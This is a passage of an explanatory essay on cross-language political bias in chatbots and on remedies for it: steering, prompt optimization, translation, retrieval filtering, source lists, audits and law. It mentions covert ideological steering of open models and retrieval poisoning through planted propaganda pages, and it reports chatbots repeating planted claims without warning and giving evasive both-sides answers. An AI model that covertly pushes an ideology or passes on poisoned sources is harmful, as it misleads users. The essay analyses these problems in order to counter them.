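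A model that scores zero on the Political Compass isn't necessarily impartial. When a question has a factual answer, steering a model toward the middle can make it evasive, like the chatbots Samokhodskyi criticized for calling blame for the war a matter of perspective. Gurgurov and colleagues also warn that someone could use steering to promote an ideology without users' knowledge, and anyone who runs an open model can try it.

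### Better prompts and silent translation

Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's survey answers closer to that country's, and a program can search for a wording that works better than a person's. Eren and colleagues had one model propose instructions, measured how far each left the answers, on average, from a set of countries on the cultural map, and kept the best. They then measured the distance for countries left out of the search. The table compares the hand-written line "You are a citizen of X" with the search method that worked best overall.

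| Model | Hand-written prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The prompt search helped four of the five models and made Llama 3.3 worse. The results depended heavily on which model proposed the instructions. When a tiny Llama model proposed them, the optimized prompt for Gemma 3 did worse than the hand-written one. Even when the average improved, the models' answers ended up further from those of some countries. The test used new countries but the same ten survey questions, all in English, so it can't show whether the prompts improve advice on other subjects. Eren and colleagues make the same point about open-ended conversations.

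Silent translation is a blunter remedy, in which the chatbot translates every question into English, answers it and translates the answer back without telling the user. This would remove most differences caused by prompt language, but it would also add translation errors and lose clues such as a formal "you". Parents asking about a childhood vaccine would probably get the American schedule even more often than they do now.

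Waight and colleagues object that translation, like heavy post-training, would remove "just a visible symptom". State-scripted text would still be in the training data and could still affect English answers, as it did in their Llama experiment. Translation would also hide the influence from researchers outside the companies, who detect it mainly by comparing a model's answers in two languages. That comparison would show nothing if both answers had started out in English.

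### Choosing what a chatbot retrieves

A developer can change what a chatbot retrieves without retraining the model. The simplest method is to block outlets that are under sanctions or that a rating service considers unreliable. *SWARM* (2026) tested this on 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained readers had marked whether each page supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because such content also appeared on mainstream sites.

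Reading each page works better but still makes many mistakes. The best language model in *SWARM* had an F1 score of 0.73. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged pages that really support propaganda, with recall, the share of all such pages that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the filter's precision and recall were both 0.73, it would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of the pages it flagged would be harmless. Smaller models tended to flag a page merely because it discussed a propaganda narrative, so a chatbot that relied on one of them might discard the most useful fact-checks.

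Adding sources from the other side isn't a sufficient remedy. In Li and colleagues' test of disputed territories, retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Mixing articles from rival states caused the largest drops. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 comparisons, but that result is partly circular because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

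When reliable sources are scarce, a chatbot can tell the user so. Most answers based on Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did not. A useful warning would say that the claim comes from a single website and that no independent outlet has confirmed it. The chatbot would have to recognize copies, since a hundred Pravda sites with the same story are one source. Such warnings would sometimes appear on true stories that a local newspaper reported first, and users may stop reading them if they appear too often.

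Warnings leave data voids in place, and filling them takes reporters or fact-checkers who work in the language. Models more often reject falsehoods that a fact-checker has addressed, which suggests that this work helps. But the work is slow and expensive, and a correction can draw attention to a rumor that few people had heard. Publishing the correction where chatbots and search engines can find it, without promoting it on social media, would reduce that risk.

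### Who decides which sources count?

Filtering out state-controlled media requires a list of controlled outlets, and experts change their minds about which outlets belong on it. Li and colleagues take their labels from State Media Monitor. When it reclassified the US Agency for Global Media as controlled, the label changed on about 9 million English pages. A developer that removed every "controlled" outlet would now lose Voice of America and Al Jazeera along with RT.

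Regulators' lists carry a similar risk. In December 2022, the Latvian regulator whose work Bergmanis and colleagues cite revoked the license of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel in exile, after a presenter spoke about helping Russian soldiers. Even if one accepts Latvia's reasons, one can doubt that a broadcasting regulator should help determine what information a model has about Russia.

Governments can also define neutrality to suit themselves. China's rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models that federal agencies buy. A developer that follows either adopts that government's definition of bias. The Chinese rules reach much further, because they cover services to the public, while the American order covers only government purchases.

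Publishing the list, the reason for each entry and a way to appeal would limit abuse. Ranking a doubtful source lower instead of deleting it would also help, because a chatbot could still quote RT when someone asks what RT said. Private rating services are less exposed to a change of government, but they need to please their customers, and a developer that buys ratings should let outsiders check them.

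### Audits, account bans and the law

Each of these remedies needs continued testing after it is adopted. Waight and colleagues reran their main audits when newer models came out and found the same pattern. Developers could run such audits before each release. They would need to break down the results by language and topic, since averages hide the largest gaps.

Audits should also report how large the gaps are, because the number of significant differences can rise even as the gaps shrink. Gurgurov and colleagues compared 14 languages, or 91 pairs, and found significant differences on the social scale in 28 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse and 53 pairs for the 32-billion-parameter version. But the larger model's positions were closer together, and its steadier answers probably made small differences easier to detect.

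The leading developers test for even-handedness, but the tests they published in late 2025 centered on the United States. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, on 150 topics, and checked whether the models helped both sides equally well. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics and began with American English. A model could pass both tests and still side less firmly with Ukraine in Russian than in Ukrainian. Extending the tests to other languages is feasible, since Amayuelas and colleagues used a similar paired test in a study of 16 languages. The main obstacle is finding people who can check the automated judge in each language.

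Banning accounts used in influence operations can interrupt an operation and reveal its methods, as the OpenAI and Anthropic reports show, but it doesn't change how a chatbot answers anyone else. Operators can also switch to open models that they run on their own computers.

European law partly addresses several of the causes but does not require equal treatment of languages. Under the EU's AI Act, developers that have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of content. The list could show that a developer collected many pages from Xinhua, but not how much of Xinhua's wording arrived through other sites. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers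 of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act does not require them to publish results by language.

EU sanctions have banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik content since March 2022. The regulation predates ChatGPT, and its examples of distribution channels include internet providers and video-sharing platforms but not chatbots. Services the Commission designates as very large search engines must also assess their effects on elections and public debate.

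In the United States, no federal statute requires a private chatbot to be politically even-handed or to work equally well in different languages. The 2025 executive order gives developers that want federal contracts a reason to test for bias, but not in Russian or Chinese. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity work there for foreign governments to register and label their material. That law made the Israeli contracts described earlier public, but a chatbot that summarizes labeled material may leave out the label.

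### The same answer everywhere, or a local one?

Even a developer with complete control over a model's answers in every language would have to choose between giving everyone the same answer and adapting answers to each audience. Today's methods often take the shared answer from English or from the model's own majority answer, which leans toward the values of northern Europe and the English-speaking countries. An answer adapted to local opinion may also reflect the views of the government that shaped that opinion. Optimizing a prompt to match a country's survey answers can't separate what people believe freely from what they have learned from a controlled press or are afraid to deny.

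A common proposal is to keep facts the same across languages and let values vary. This works for many questions, including the mother's question about when Russia invaded Ukraine, but it is not enough on its own for two harder ones.

A map or a one-word answer to "Whose is Crimea?" has to pick a country. Li and colleagues quote Russian state media saying in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian state media saying that Russia "annexed" it. Some parts of the question are factual and have the same answer in every language. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and both governments claim it. In March 2014, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. A chatbot can state all this in both Russian and Ukrainian, and attribute "rejoined" to those who use it. If it instead treated the dispute as a difference in values and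 varied its answer by language, it would give Russian speakers the Kremlin's version.

The proposal therefore still works if the chatbot divides the question, but it can't do so by counting sources. The dataset that Li and colleagues analyzed had 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled media and 4,066 from Ukrainian. Following the volume of text would favor Russia's account by about 50 to 1, while giving each side equal space would present the legal status of Crimea as more open than most governments consider it.

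Suppose a teenager in Kazan asks a chatbot, in Russian, whether it is wrong to be gay. Some of what he needs is factual and shouldn't change with the language. The World Health Organization stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1990, and Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist in 2023, so he could be in danger if he speaks openly. But his question is about values. In surveys, most Russians disapprove of homosexuality, and the law prohibits people from publicly arguing otherwise. If the chatbot adapts its values to its audience, it tells him that being gay is wrong, and the state has in effect determined the answer. If it doesn't, it gives him the same answer it would give in Stockholm, which many Russians would regard as foreign interference.

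Reporting opinion without adopting it helps a little. The chatbot can explain that most people around him disapprove, that others in Russia do not, and that the law keeps the second group quiet. But he didn't ask what other people think, and if the chatbot carefully avoids saying whether he is wrong, he may take that as a yes. The proposal doesn't resolve this, because the developer first has to decide which values to keep the same for every audience. The developer could at least publish that decision and apply it in every language, so that people in Kazan and Stockholm can see whose judgment they are getting.
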